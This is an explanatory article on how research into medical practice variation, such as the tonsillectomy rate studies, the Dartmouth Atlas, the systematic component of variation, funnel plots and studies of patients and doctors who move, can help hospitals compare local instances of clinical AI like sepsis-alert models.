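# Variation between hospitals in medical practice and in clinical AI: what practice-variation research and audit and feedback can teach

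## Practice variation and clinical AI: the background

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals run software that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. One of the most widely used models comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the model's second version at four US health systems. Two of the sites, the University of Michigan's in Ann Arbor and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) in Portland, were large academic hospitals that treat complicated cases. For each site, the researchers took the threshold at which the alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, about one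 in eight flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, compared with one in four at OHSU.

A manager at Michigan cannot tell from the two figures whether the fault lies in the software, the way the hospital set it up, or the data it receives. There may also be no fault, because OHSU may treat more sepsis. Researchers who study differences in medical treatment have worked on the same problem since the 1930s, so their methods are the obvious place to look for help.

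### Practice variation and the right rate

Practice variation means differences between areas, hospitals or clinicians in how often they use a treatment or test, or make a diagnosis. Wennberg (2011), in *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice*, traces the research to Alison Glover's 1938 study of tonsil removal among British schoolchildren. American research grew quickly after Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small area variations in health care delivery*, reported wide variation among neighbouring communities in Vermont. According to Mahar, in *Braveheart*, 70% of children in Stowe, Vermont, had had their tonsils removed by the age of 15, compared with 20% in Waterbury, ten miles away.

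The rates don't show whether Stowe's doctors were operating too often or Waterbury's too seldom. *Determinants of Medical Practice Variation Among Primary Care Physicians* distinguishes practice variation, which compares providers with one another, from overuse and underuse, which can be judged only against a standard of care outside that comparison.

Some of the difference between two places may be justified. Unwarranted variation is the part that patients' illness, patients' preferences and sound evidence do not explain. *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* points out that Wennberg's approach treats it as a residual, meaning whatever remains after accounting for illness and preference. The weakness of this approach is that differences in illness that researchers fail to record end up in the residual and look like bad practice.

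Researchers therefore try to correct for case-mix, the make-up of a site's patients by age, illness, severity and other traits that affect results. They usually do this by standardisation, which recalculates sites' results as if all had the same case-mix. In comparisons between areas, the place effect is the part of the difference that comes from an area's clinicians and facilities rather than its patients.

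Even a perfect correction doesn't show which rate is right, and the answer depends on the kind of care. *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (Wennberg, 2002) sorts care into three categories. One is effective care, whose benefits far outweigh its harms, so nearly every eligible patient should receive it. A standard example is beta blockers, drugs that protect the heart after a heart attack. Wennberg compared 37 US regions that contained top-ranked academic heart hospitals. Even in the best region, only 83% of ideal candidates left hospital with the drug, and in the worst fewer than 40% did.

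Care is preference-sensitive when a condition has more than one acceptable treatment and patients weigh the benefits and harms differently. Surgery for an enlarged prostate is an example. In the early 1980s, its use in the US depended on local urologists' theories about its value. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* (Goodman and Goodman, 2017) recounts later studies which found that the operation made urination easier but caused incontinence and sexual dysfunction far more often than doctors had thought. Patients' average preferences favoured fewer operations than urologists were performing. The right rate is the one informed patients would choose, and it can differ between regions without anyone being at fault.

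Supply-sensitive care rises and falls with the local number of beds and doctors. A doctor who sees a patient with worsening heart failure can often either admit the patient or step up treatment at home, and plentiful beds lower the threshold for admission without the doctor noticing. Medical theory does not specify a right rate of admission. Goodman and Goodman know of no evidence that US patients are harmed where beds and admissions are fewer, which suggests that the lower rates are adequate but does not identify the best one. Supply-sensitive and preference-sensitive care together account for most spending by Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, according to Wennberg (2005) in *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions*.

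A sepsis alert doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. Prompt treatment for sepsis resembles effective care, because every patient with sepsis should get it, but an alert that flagged every patient would be useless even though it caught every case. The right number of alerts depends on how many false alarms staff have time to check for each case they catch. With clinical AI, a hospital can look up afterwards whether a flagged patient had the condition. If hospitals record the condition in the same way, this provides the outside standard that Stowe and Waterbury lacked for tonsillectomy.

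### Audit and feedback

The main tool for narrowing unwarranted variation is audit and feedback, which means measuring clinical performance over a period and reporting the results to those responsible. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes it as a cycle in which an organisation picks a topic, chooses criteria, measures performance against them, makes changes and measures again. Repetition matters because a busy clinician can set aside a single report but will find it harder to ignore a gap that reappears every quarter while colleagues improve.

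According to Ivers and Foy, audit and feedback rests on the assumptions that someone can measure the relevant aspects of care accurately and quickly, and that professionals who learn of a gap between desired and actual performance will try to close it.

They also distinguish audit and feedback from clinical decision support, which prompts a specific decision about a specific patient during care. A sepsis alert is decision support. A monthly report to the ward on the share of its sepsis alerts that proved correct would be audit and feedback, and the alert would be one of the things audited.

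### One system, many instances

An instance is one site's running copy of an AI system, with its own version, settings, data feed and local fitting. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much of an instance is local, using the example of Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital group in the north-eastern US. Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospital group matched each input to a field in its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past encounters. Michigan and OHSU also used local fine-tuning, which means refitting a supplied model on one site's past records before using it there. Their two instances therefore had the same design but different fitted values.

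The table below turns the published rates for the two hospitals into counts per 1,000 patients, treating each hospital visit as one patient.

| Of 1,000 patients | Michigan | OHSU |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, flagged | 25 | 38 |
| Sepsis, not flagged | 16 | 26 |
| No sepsis, flagged | 163 | 112 |
| No sepsis, not flagged | 796 | 824 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert flags. The researchers chose thresholds that made it about 60% at both hospitals (25 of 41 patients at Michigan and 38 of 64 at OHSU). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the alert does not flag, which was 83% at Michigan and 88% at OHSU. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. At Michigan, 25 of the 188 flagged patients had it, a PPV of 13%. At OHSU, 38 of 150 did, a PPV of 25% (the published figure, from unrounded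 data, is 26%).

PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If Michigan had OHSU's 64 cases per 1,000 patients and kept its own sensitivity and specificity, its PPV would rise from 13% to about 19%, roughly half the distance to OHSU's figure, with no change to the software. Even from this crude standardisation, the manager can see that the raw difference in PPV overstates any problem with the Michigan instance.

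All these measures depend on the alert threshold, the score above which the system alerts staff, but the AUROC does not. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Michigan's 41 patients with sepsis and 959 without make 39,319 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. An AUROC of 0.82 means the patient with sepsis has the higher score in about 32,000 of them. OHSU's AUROC was 0.85.

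A model can rank patients well and still give misleading risks. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates that occur. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should turn out to have the condition. Halving every prediction would make a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from their instance did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed between hospitals. It was 14 at Michigan and 29 at OHSU, so a shared threshold of 29 would have missed a larger share of cases at Michigan than at OHSU.

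### Five places where instances can differ

The first factor is the patients, whom a hospital cannot change to suit its software. How many of them have the condition affects PPV, as the table shows, and the type of patient also affects how well a model performs. Within the one instance at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues attribute the difference to the patients, because nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill and a model has less to distinguish them by.

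Hospitals have partial control over the data their AI systems receive. In medical imaging, scanners and the protocols for using them vary between sites, and *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) lists both as reasons why a system may perform worse at some institutions than at others. The sepsis model is vulnerable to late blood counts. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care if the count has not come back, and for that reason Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 15% at OHSU. A laboratory manager could shorten the wait for blood counts.

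Hospitals have the most freedom over configuration. This includes the version, the alert threshold, any local fine-tuning and, for language models, the prompt (the written instructions that accompany each request). *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a language model at a large Dutch academic hospital that drafted answers using a different prompt for each of four kinds of message. Such local choices can matter more than the product itself. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based product that warns of unsafe prescriptions. With every warning switched on, it scored 94%. Hospitals that used it in 2018 averaged 66% and ranged from 24% to 100%, and the brand of record system explained almost none of the variation.

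Clinicians cannot see some of the ways an AI system they use is configured. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, ran one medical language model in a standard set-up and again with the work split between two processors. The model, questions and prompts stayed the same, but the outputs differed on about a quarter of 48,622 exam questions. Two hospitals using the same model may therefore get different answers, though the test does not show which output was right.

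Outcome labels are the records used to decide whether a patient had the condition that the system predicted. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters and counted sepsis in 2.9%, 1.2% and 2.0% of them. Each hospital can choose its own definition, but comparisons between hospitals require a shared one. Even a shared definition may not be enough. The definition that Wong and colleagues used counts a case only if clinicians ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so a hospital whose doctors order them more readily will record more sepsis. An alert that prompts those orders can also help create the label that makes the alert count as correct. Sepsis rates at the four health systems did not shift after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely there.

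The last step in the chain is how staff respond. Even if a model has a good AUROC, its alert can't help a patient if nobody reads it. The review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* reports that responses to sepsis alerts varied with workload and clinical context, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement warns of systematic differences in how care teams use the same tool. Hospitals can work to improve staff response through training, staffing and rules for silencing repeat alerts.

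### Three conditions for using the older research

Research on practice variation can guide the correction of AI only if hospitals measure differences in the same way. That includes using the same outcome label and the same unit of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* contrasts evaluations that count each patient once with evaluations that count every score, of which a patient may have hundreds. A difference between hospitals can disappear depending on which unit is used. When Wong and colleagues counted every score and asked whether sepsis followed within four hours, PPV was about 2% at both Michigan and OHSU, and the gap that worried the manager nearly disappeared. But a gap in sensitivity appeared, with 25% at Michigan and 42% at OHSU.

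It must also be possible to separate the effects of case-mix from how the instance works. Adjusting for the number of sepsis cases, as in the calculation above, is easy, but it leaves differences in severity and in other illnesses, which can lower specificity and AUROC even at a hospital whose software works correctly. The adjustment also relies on recorded sepsis to measure illness, but the records partly reflect how staff order tests.

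Finally, feedback must reach someone able to act on it. Audit and feedback usually goes to individual clinicians, but Ivers and Foy note that it may instead go to a team or an organisation's leaders, depending on who could be responsible for the improvement. For an AI system, that person may not work on the ward. A nurse who learns that most alerts are false cannot refit the model, and the hospital's technical staff cannot alter a structure that the vendor has fixed. Epic told the trade journalist Anuja Vaidya that its current sepsis model has built-in localisation to deal with variability between sites, which makes the customer responsible for part of the adjustment. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had used this localisation, and their AUROCs still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Without results from a version that was not fitted locally, we cannot tell how much localisation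 narrowed that range.

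## Comparing rates between areas and hospitals

The oldest way to study practice variation is to compare how often people in different areas receive a treatment, relative to the number of residents. Hospitals can compare AI alert rates in the same way. The method is cheap and needs no experiment, but the results depend on how researchers draw the area boundaries, whom they count and how they measure variation.

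### Tonsils in England and Vermont

Glover's 1938 study covered children in public elementary schools. Local education authorities ran the schools, so the areas were already defined, and official records listed the operations. Goodman (2019), in *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care*, gives rates of 5.7 operations per 100 children in Blyth, 3.1 in Oxford, 2.2 in London and 1.0 in Cambridge.

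Illness was an unlikely explanation for the differences. Van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues (2020) report in *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* that the children lived in similar neighbourhoods and had similar illnesses. Glover attributed the differences to medical opinion. The yearly totals for England and Wales also suggest that illness was not the cause. Operations rose from 42,004 in 1919 to 110,239 in 1931 and then fell by a third in three years, faster than throat disease is likely to have changed.

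Doctors had reasons to remove tonsils that had little to do with sore throats. Dwyer-Hemmings (2018), in *‘A Wicked Operation’?*, describes how the School Medical Service, established in 1908, required education authorities to provide medical inspections for pupils, which gave doctors many more children to refer. Surgeons often earned a fee for each operation, and according to a popular theory, infected tonsils spread disease around the body. London County Council (1925) found that an influx of younger pupils, who had enlarged tonsils more often, accounted for only a quarter of a jump in referrals for the condition. The share of children referred had also risen within each age group, which could mean either that disease had become more common or that doctors were referring more readily.

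Wennberg and Gittelsohn had to draw their own areas in Vermont. They grouped towns by the hospital that residents used most, which produced 13 "hospital service areas" (Bronner and Goodman, 2022, *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*). They used discharge records, surveys and Medicare claims to calculate admissions, operations, staff, beds and spending per resident. Because the rates were per resident, an operation on a child who travelled elsewhere for it still counted towards the child's home area.

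Children in Morrisville were more than 10 times as likely to have their tonsils removed as children in Middlebury, according to Kent Stater's newspaper column *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*. The difference between Stowe and Waterbury was smaller, but their figures cover all of childhood, and a child's tonsils can be removed only once.

The researchers had expected to find places with too little care. They found large differences in most of what they measured, even though the state was small and rural and its people were much alike. Areas with more doctors providing a service used more of it, and age-adjusted death rates were no lower in areas that spent more. Differences in illness are therefore unlikely to explain the variation, but they can't be ruled out, because hospital records don't show, for example, how many untreated children had diseased tonsils.

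### The Dartmouth Atlas and later rate studies

Wennberg's group extended the method to the whole US in the Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care, first published in 1996. The team assigned each postal code to the area whose hospitals admitted the largest share of its Medicare patients, which produced 3,436 hospital service areas. People in cities often cross the boundaries of such small areas, so the team combined these areas into 306 larger regions, based on where patients went for major heart surgery, so that most residents' care took place inside their own region.

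Many of the regions that used the most supply-sensitive care had low rates of effective care, so regions that provided more care were not necessarily more thorough. Later editions compared individual hospitals. Across 48 Los Angeles hospitals, Medicare's spending on chronically ill patients in their last two years of life varied more than twofold.

Bronner and Goodman, who work at the institute that produces the Atlas, believe this research has shown beyond reasonable doubt that unwarranted variation exists. The first edition of the Atlas adjusted rates of use only for the make-up of the population, such as age, so it cannot support that conclusion on its own.

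Newer studies adjust for more differences between populations. *Identifying potentially low value surgical care* (2024) looked for operations in England whose rates varied widely between local health service areas and that were also becoming more common. The study adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation, then repeated the analysis adjusting only for age and sex. The second analysis matters because adjustment can hide a real shortfall in care. If surgeons in poor areas operate too rarely on people who need surgery, adjusting for deprivation makes the low rate look normal.

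### Measuring the spread

Most reports of variation lead with the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. This ratio is easy to understand, but it depends entirely on two places, often small ones where a few cases change the rate a great deal. Ibáñez, Librero and colleagues (2009), in *Is there much variation in variation?*, calculated it for operations in 147 Spanish health areas. The ratio for appendix removal was 20.6, but it fell to 2.5 when they left out the top and bottom 5% of areas. They could not calculate it for pacemakers because at least one area had no cases, which made the lowest rate zero.

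Ratios from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Van Munster and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on children's tonsil and adenoid surgery and found differences of more than tenfold only in the earliest. The decline could come from using larger areas, or a different number of them, rather than from more consistent practice. The reviewers found no evidence that better guidelines had reduced the variation.

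One remedy is to compare less extreme areas. *The Swiss health care atlas* first uses a statistical model to pull unreliable rates from small areas towards the average, then takes the ratio of the rate 80% of the way up the ranking to the rate 20% of the way up. For children's hospital stays for mental illness in northern New England, Goodman reports a highest-to-lowest ratio of 9.5, but a ratio of 1.9 between the 75th and 25th percentiles.

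The systematic component of variation (SCV) uses every area and subtracts the differences that chance alone would produce. It starts from the number of cases each place would have if the overall rates for each age and sex applied to its own people. With *N* places, *O* observed cases and *E* expected cases in each, the formula is:

$$\text{SCV}=\frac{100}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i^2}-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{E_i}\right)$$

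The first sum measures how far each place is from its expected number, as a share of that number. The second is the size that the first would have, on average, if only chance were at work. Suppose that five hospitals each expect 100 sepsis alerts in a month:

| Hospital | Observed alerts | Gap as a share of expected | Gap squared | Chance (1/*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −0.40 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
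| B | 90 | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| D | 110 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| E | 140 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Total | 500 | | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Subtracting 0.05 from 0.34 leaves 0.29. Dividing by five hospitals gives 0.058, and multiplying by 100 gives an SCV of 5.8. Because 0.058 is a variance, its square root, 0.24, is a standard deviation, so the hospitals' underlying alert rates typically differ from the expected rate by about 24%.

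Researchers usually compare the SCV with cut-offs of 3, 5 and 10. *Geographic variation in the utilisation of specialist healthcare*, a Norwegian study, treats values above 3 as a likely sign of differences in medical practice, 5 to 10 as high variation and anything above 10 as extremely high. On that scale, 5.8 is high. *Practice variation in surgical treatment for lumbar degenerative disc disease* classes everything below 5 as low, so labels differ even among studies that use the same formula.

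The cut-offs apply only to the version multiplied by 100. Ibáñez and colleagues reported unscaled values of 0.07 for hip fracture admissions and 0.25 for knee replacement, which correspond to 7 and 25. Anyone who compared 0.25 with a cut-off of 3 would conclude that knee replacement hardly varied in Spain, although it varied the most of the six procedures and conditions studied.

The hip fracture figure also shows that passing a cut-off is weak evidence of differences in medical practice. Doctors diagnose and operate on almost all hip fractures, as *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* explains, so the rate mostly depends on how many people break a hip. Yet a value of 7 counts as high. The SCV removes variation due to chance, but not differences in illness that age and sex do not capture. An SCV of 5.8 for sepsis alerts could likewise come from differences in how ill the patients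 are.

One further check is to recalculate the SCV after leaving out A and E, as the Norwegian researchers did with their highest and lowest areas. The SCV of the other three hospitals is slightly below zero, which means they differ no more than expected by chance. The manager of the group can therefore investigate A and E and leave B and D alone.

The other check is whether the alerts are independent. The chance term in the formula assumes they are, but one deteriorating patient can set off several alerts. Ibáñez and colleagues warn of the same problem with patients who return to hospital repeatedly. If every flagged patient triggered four alerts, 100 alerts would come from 25 patients, and the chance term would be four times as large. The SCV would fall from 5.8 to 2.8, below even the lowest cut-off. Counting flagged patients instead of alerts avoids the problem.

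Ibáñez and colleagues also tested the measures on simulated data. They raised the rate by 20% or 60% in 10, 20 or 40 of their 147 areas and generated 2,000 samples for each combination. The chi-squared test, a standard significance test, detected differences between areas well, but its value was also higher for more common procedures. The SCV did not have this problem. The researchers preferred a related measure, the empirical Bayes estimate, which gives more weight to areas with more reliable rates. It was the best at separating large from small variation. They recommend showing any measure beside the values it would take if all areas had the same underlying rate.

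### Chance in a single hospital's figures

The SCV describes a whole group of hospitals, so analysts often use a funnel plot to pick out individual ones. Each hospital is a dot, with the number of cases audited along the bottom and the hospital's rate up the side. A horizontal line marks the overall rate, and curved limits above and below it show how far a hospital's observed rate would usually vary by chance if its true rate equalled the overall rate. The limits narrow as the number of cases grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

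Suppose that 20% of a group's sepsis alerts are true, so its PPV is 20%. For a hospital that audits *n* alerts, the 95% limits are approximately:

$$20\%\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{n}}$$

With 100 audited alerts, the limits run from about 12% to 28%. With 1,000, they narrow to about 17.5% to 22.5%. Michigan's PPV of 13% and OHSU's of 26% would both fall inside the limits if each hospital had audited 100 alerts, and well outside them if each had audited 1,000.

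Hospitals inside the funnel plot's limits may still differ from each other, because the plot compares each one with the group. If two identical hospitals had 100 alerts each, chance would produce a gap of more than about 11 points only one time in twenty. Michigan and OHSU are 13 points apart, so a direct comparison would show a difference that the funnel plot does not.

Plots with many hospitals have the opposite weakness, because some hospitals will fall outside the limits by chance. If 200 hospitals had identical true rates, about ten would fall outside 95% limits. Analysts therefore often add wider limits, commonly 99.8%, and reserve the more serious investigations for hospitals outside those. For a hospital with 100 audited alerts, the 99.8% limits are about 12 percentage points either side of the 20% line.

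At Michigan's rate of 188 flagged patients per 1,000, a hospital needs about 5,300 patients to collect 1,000 flags, which would not take a large hospital long. But if clinicians must read each record to decide whether the patient had sepsis, their time will limit the audit more than the number of alerts will. A larger audit also doesn't correct for case-mix, so a hospital can still be far outside the limits because its patients are different.

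### What the rates leave open

Mahar recalls that Wennberg and Gittelsohn admitted in 1973 that they could not say which rate represented a better use of resources. Comparing more areas does not answer that question. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* reports a 6.5-fold difference in rates across Australia but also states that small-area studies cannot establish the appropriate rate.

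Goodman calculated that Texas would use 14,852 fewer days of special care a year if every region treated babies born slightly early as Houston did. The figure is useful for showing how large the possible reduction is, but fewer days would be a real saving only if Houston's babies are getting enough care, which a comparison of days in care cannot establish.

For tonsillectomy, the outside evidence came from trials. A 1984 trial that Goodman summarises compared surgery with no surgery in 91 children with frequent throat infections. Those who had the operation got 1.2 fewer sore throats a year over three years. Only about a tenth of children referred for surgery were as severely affected as those in the trial. The variation in rates had given researchers a reason to ask whether the operation worked, but they could not have learned from it how large the benefit was, or that the trial had not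 measured the benefit for most referred children.

Rates also don't show why places differ. In Vermont, areas with more surgeons had more surgery, but surgeons may also settle where there is more work. Similarly, Hospital E's 140 AI alerts could result from sicker patients, a lower alert threshold or a faulty data feed, and each would produce the same dot on a funnel plot.

### Residents and scored patients

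Glover calculated rates among all the pupils in a district, and Wennberg and Gittelsohn among all the residents of an area. An audit of a sepsis model usually uses only the patients who came to the hospital and received a score. That denominator is right for measuring how well the alert works among the patients it scores, but it makes rates harder to compare between hospitals, because each hospital's admission decisions partly determine which patients are counted.

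Two hypothetical towns each have 100,000 people and 200 cases of sepsis a year, all of which reach the local hospital. One hospital has more beds and admits an extra 5,000 patients with milder illnesses, none of whom has sepsis. Both hospitals run identical AI instances that score every admitted patient. The instances flag 60% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flag 15% of the others.

| In one year | Fewer beds | More beds |
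|---|---|---|
| Patients scored | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 200 |
| Sepsis, flagged | 120 | 120 |
| No sepsis, flagged | 720 | 1,470 |
| PPV | 14% | 8% |

The hospital with more beds has a PPV just over half that of the other hospital, although both use the same software and it detects the same number of cases per resident. Its staff have twice as many false alarms to check, which matters to them, but refitting the model would be the wrong response. In practice, the milder patients would probably set off fewer false alarms than this example assumes, which would narrow the gap. Supply-sensitive care, the subject of much of the Dartmouth research, thus changes the apparent performance of an AI system.

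The audit omits people who never receive a score. A patient with sepsis whom the emergency department sends home unscored does not lower the alert's sensitivity, and neither do the cases that Wong and colleagues excluded because blood counts came late. A count based on an area's residents could include these patients if someone eventually recorded the sepsis. But it does not distinguish people who were never ill from patients whom the hospital failed, so it needs a separate measure of how common the illness is.

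Bronner and Goodman think patient selection is much more likely to distort comparisons of hospitals than comparisons of regions. Famous hospitals attract unusual cases from far away, while a region includes everyone who lives there. To compare hospitals, the Atlas team looked back at the last 6 to 24 months of care for chronically ill patients who had died. All of them had been gravely ill, which makes the groups more alike. But a hospital that kept more of its patients alive would have fewer of them in the comparison. Bronner and Goodman answer that hospitals also showed similar patterns when researchers instead followed chronically ill patients forward in time. Looking back from death would be a poor choice for a sepsis alert, because the alert is meant to prevent deaths.

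Goodman's Texas study started from live births and assigned babies to regions by where their mothers lived, so no hospital could change the denominator by admitting more babies to intensive care. Sepsis has no equivalent of a birth register. The nearest substitute a hospital group has is to count everyone who arrives at its emergency departments, including patients whom staff send home or the software never scores.

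## Studies of patients and doctors who move

An area's treatment rates depend on its patients as well as its doctors and hospitals, and a map of the rates cannot separate these effects. Researchers have estimated the effect of place by studying people who move to another area, because they keep their illnesses and preferences but change doctors. Researchers have also used these moves to check whether the diagnoses used in case-mix adjustment measure illness equally well everywhere.

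### From Miami to Minneapolis

In 2010, Medicare spent an average of $14,423 on each enrollee in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, imagine a patient who moves from Miami to Minneapolis. If Miami's doctors and hospitals cause the whole gap, the patient's use of care should drop to the Minneapolis level immediately after the move. If the whole gap exists because Miami's residents are sicker, the patient should continue to use as much care as before. The size of a partial drop shows how much of the gap is due to the place.

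The researchers expressed this as an equation for each patient's use of care in each year:

$$y_{ijt}=\alpha_i+\gamma_j+\tau_t+x_{it}\beta+\varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of the care that patient *i*, living in area *j*, used in year *t*, valued at the same prices everywhere. The patient term *α* is the person's own level of use, wherever they live, and *γ* is the place effect. The other terms cover national changes over time (*τ*), the patient's age and the years before or after a move (*x*), and the remaining variation (*ε*). The patient term captures everything stable about a person, including unrecorded illnesses that adjusting for a list of diagnoses would miss. Because *y* is a logarithm, place effects multiply a patient's use, so a place that raises use by a fifth adds more dollars of care for a sick patient than for a healthy one.

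If nobody moved, the equation could not be solved, because high use in Miami could come from a high *γ* or from residents with high *α*s. Suppose log use falls by 0.33 among people who move from Miami to Minneapolis and rises by 0.53 among people who move the other way. Moving may itself increase the use of care, which would make the fall smaller and the rise larger by the same amount. Averaging the sizes of the two changes, (0.53 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.43, cancels that increase and leaves the place effect. The gap between the two cities' average spending is 0.61 on the log scale, so the place accounts for 70% of it and the patients for 30%.

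The two changes are invented, but Finkelstein and her co-authors also estimated a patient share of 30% for these two cities. Based on that share and the 2010 figures, an average Miami patient who moved to Minneapolis would go from $14,423 of care a year to about $9,400.

### What half a million moves showed

The study used a 20% sample of Medicare patients from 1998 to 2008. The final data covered 2.5 million people aged 65 or over, about 500,000 of whom had moved once between the 306 Dartmouth regions. In the year of the move, the movers' use of care changed by about half of the difference between the old and new regions' averages, then stayed almost flat for up to nine years.

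Finkelstein and colleagues compared regions with above-median and below-median use of health care, and attributed 47% of the difference to patients and 53% to place. The patient share ranged from 9% for the number of diagnostic tests to 71% for emergency department visits. This is probably because patients decide whether to go to an emergency department, while doctors order the tests.

The 47% also depends on the model's use of a logarithmic scale. When the researchers estimated the model in dollars, which gives more weight to expensive patients, the patient share fell to 23%. Anyone citing a single figure for the place effect therefore needs to state the scale.

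Place effects may be warranted. They were larger in regions with sicker residents, perhaps because these regions had sensibly built more hospitals and trained more specialists. Some of the variation attributed to patients could also be unwarranted, if patients ask for treatment because they misunderstand its benefits.

### What the method requires

These studies allow for movers being sicker than people who stay, and for sicker people preferring certain regions, as long as the differences are stable enough for the patient term to absorb them. This matters because migration is far from random. In the Netherlands, Salm, Kulshreshtha and Wübker (2025), in *Health drain*, estimate that internal migration between 1998 and 2018 explains 29.3% of regional variation in healthcare costs.

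The method fails if people's health changes when they move, in a way that depends on where they are going. If patients who had just had a stroke chose high-use regions, the method would count the cost of treating the stroke as a place effect. This is a real possibility, since 13% of older movers in a national US survey gave health problems or services as their reason for moving, while 31% wanted to be near their children.

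Finkelstein and colleagues looked for signs of this in the timing of changes in care. Slowly worsening health would show up as a trend before the move, and they found only a small one. They also found no spike in care that faded over the following years, which a sudden illness would usually produce. These checks make a large bias unlikely, but they would not detect a sudden illness that permanently raised a patient's need for care.

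Patients' habits could also bias the estimates. A patient used to frequent check-ups in Miami may go on asking for them in Minneapolis, and this demand would then be attributed to the patient even though Miami's doctors had encouraged it. Such habits should fade, but movers' use of care didn't drift towards the new region's average in later years. Use also changed by similar amounts after moves to higher-use and lower-use regions. If patients had been continuing treatment begun in high-use regions, it would have changed less after moves to lower-use ones. Habits formed before patients turned 65 can't be ruled out with these data.

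### The doctors' share

The place effect combines the influence of doctors with that of their surroundings, such as the supply of beds, hospital ownership and local competition. Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, separated the two by following both patients and doctors who moved. Their Medicare data from 1998 to 2013 included 1.7 million doctors, about 75,000 of whom changed region.

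When a doctor moved, the average amount of care per patient shifted by 40% to 50% of the gap between the two regions. Doctors thus seemed to carry about half of their old pattern with them. Part of that pattern might come from the patients whom a doctor attracts, so the researchers also compared different doctors' care of the same patient. They divided the difference between high-use and low-use regions as follows:

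| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| Patients' health and preferences | 46% |
| Doctors: practice style within a specialty | 20% |
| Doctors: mix of specialties | 15% |
| Practice environment | 13% |
| Which patients see which doctors | 6% |

The 35% for doctors is a cautious estimate. Patients who see more doctors in a year use more care, and the number of doctors patients see varies by region. The researchers attributed this regional variation to patients and the practice environment, although doctors cause some of it by making referrals. When they attributed the environment's part to doctors instead, the doctors' share rose to 68%.

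Cardiology is an exception. Badinski and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which David Molitor followed cardiologists who changed region and concluded that their personal styles explained only a small share of the variation. Badinski and colleagues found much the same in their own cardiology results, and they suggest that facilities for cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart, may determine what cardiologists do. *Go your own way*, which used records of all coronary catheterisations in Swedish hospitals from 2004 to 2015, also found that cardiologists who moved adapted quickly and strongly to their new surroundings.

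In prescribing, by contrast, Beheshti and Neller (2023), in *What Causes Geographic Variation in Drug Prescribing*, found that factors specific to the individual doctor explained about 60% to 70% of the variation in Medicare drug spending. A doctor can write the same prescription in any town, whereas catheterising a patient requires equipment. Feedback to individual doctors can therefore reduce more of the variation in prescribing than in cardiology, where a report to the department's managers may achieve more.

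### Why the shares differ between countries

European studies using the same method produced very different estimates of place effects. In *Causes of regional variation in health-care use*, Salm and Wuebker (2016) analysed insurance records of about seven million Germans, including some 300,000 movers. In *Causes of regional variation in Dutch healthcare expenditures*, Moura, Salm and colleagues (2019) used data on the entire Dutch population. Elek and Kungl (2023) studied Hungary and reported separate results for each type of care.

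| Country | Study | Care measured | Place share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Finkelstein and colleagues | All care, over-65s | 53% |
| Netherlands | Moura and colleagues | All spending | about 30% |
| Germany | Salm and Wuebker | Use of care | 10% |
| Hungary | Elek and Kungl | Outpatient spending | 68% |
| Hungary | Elek and Kungl | Drug spending | 35% |
| Hungary | Elek and Kungl | Inpatient spending | almost none |

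Regulation may explain the German figure. In *Sources of regional variation in healthcare utilization in Germany*, which covers care outside hospital, the same researchers again found that differences between patients accounted for nearly all the variation. They suggest that German rules keep the supply of care similar across regions. That is plausible, but Germany differs from the US in many other ways, and a study within one country cannot isolate the effect of that country's rules.

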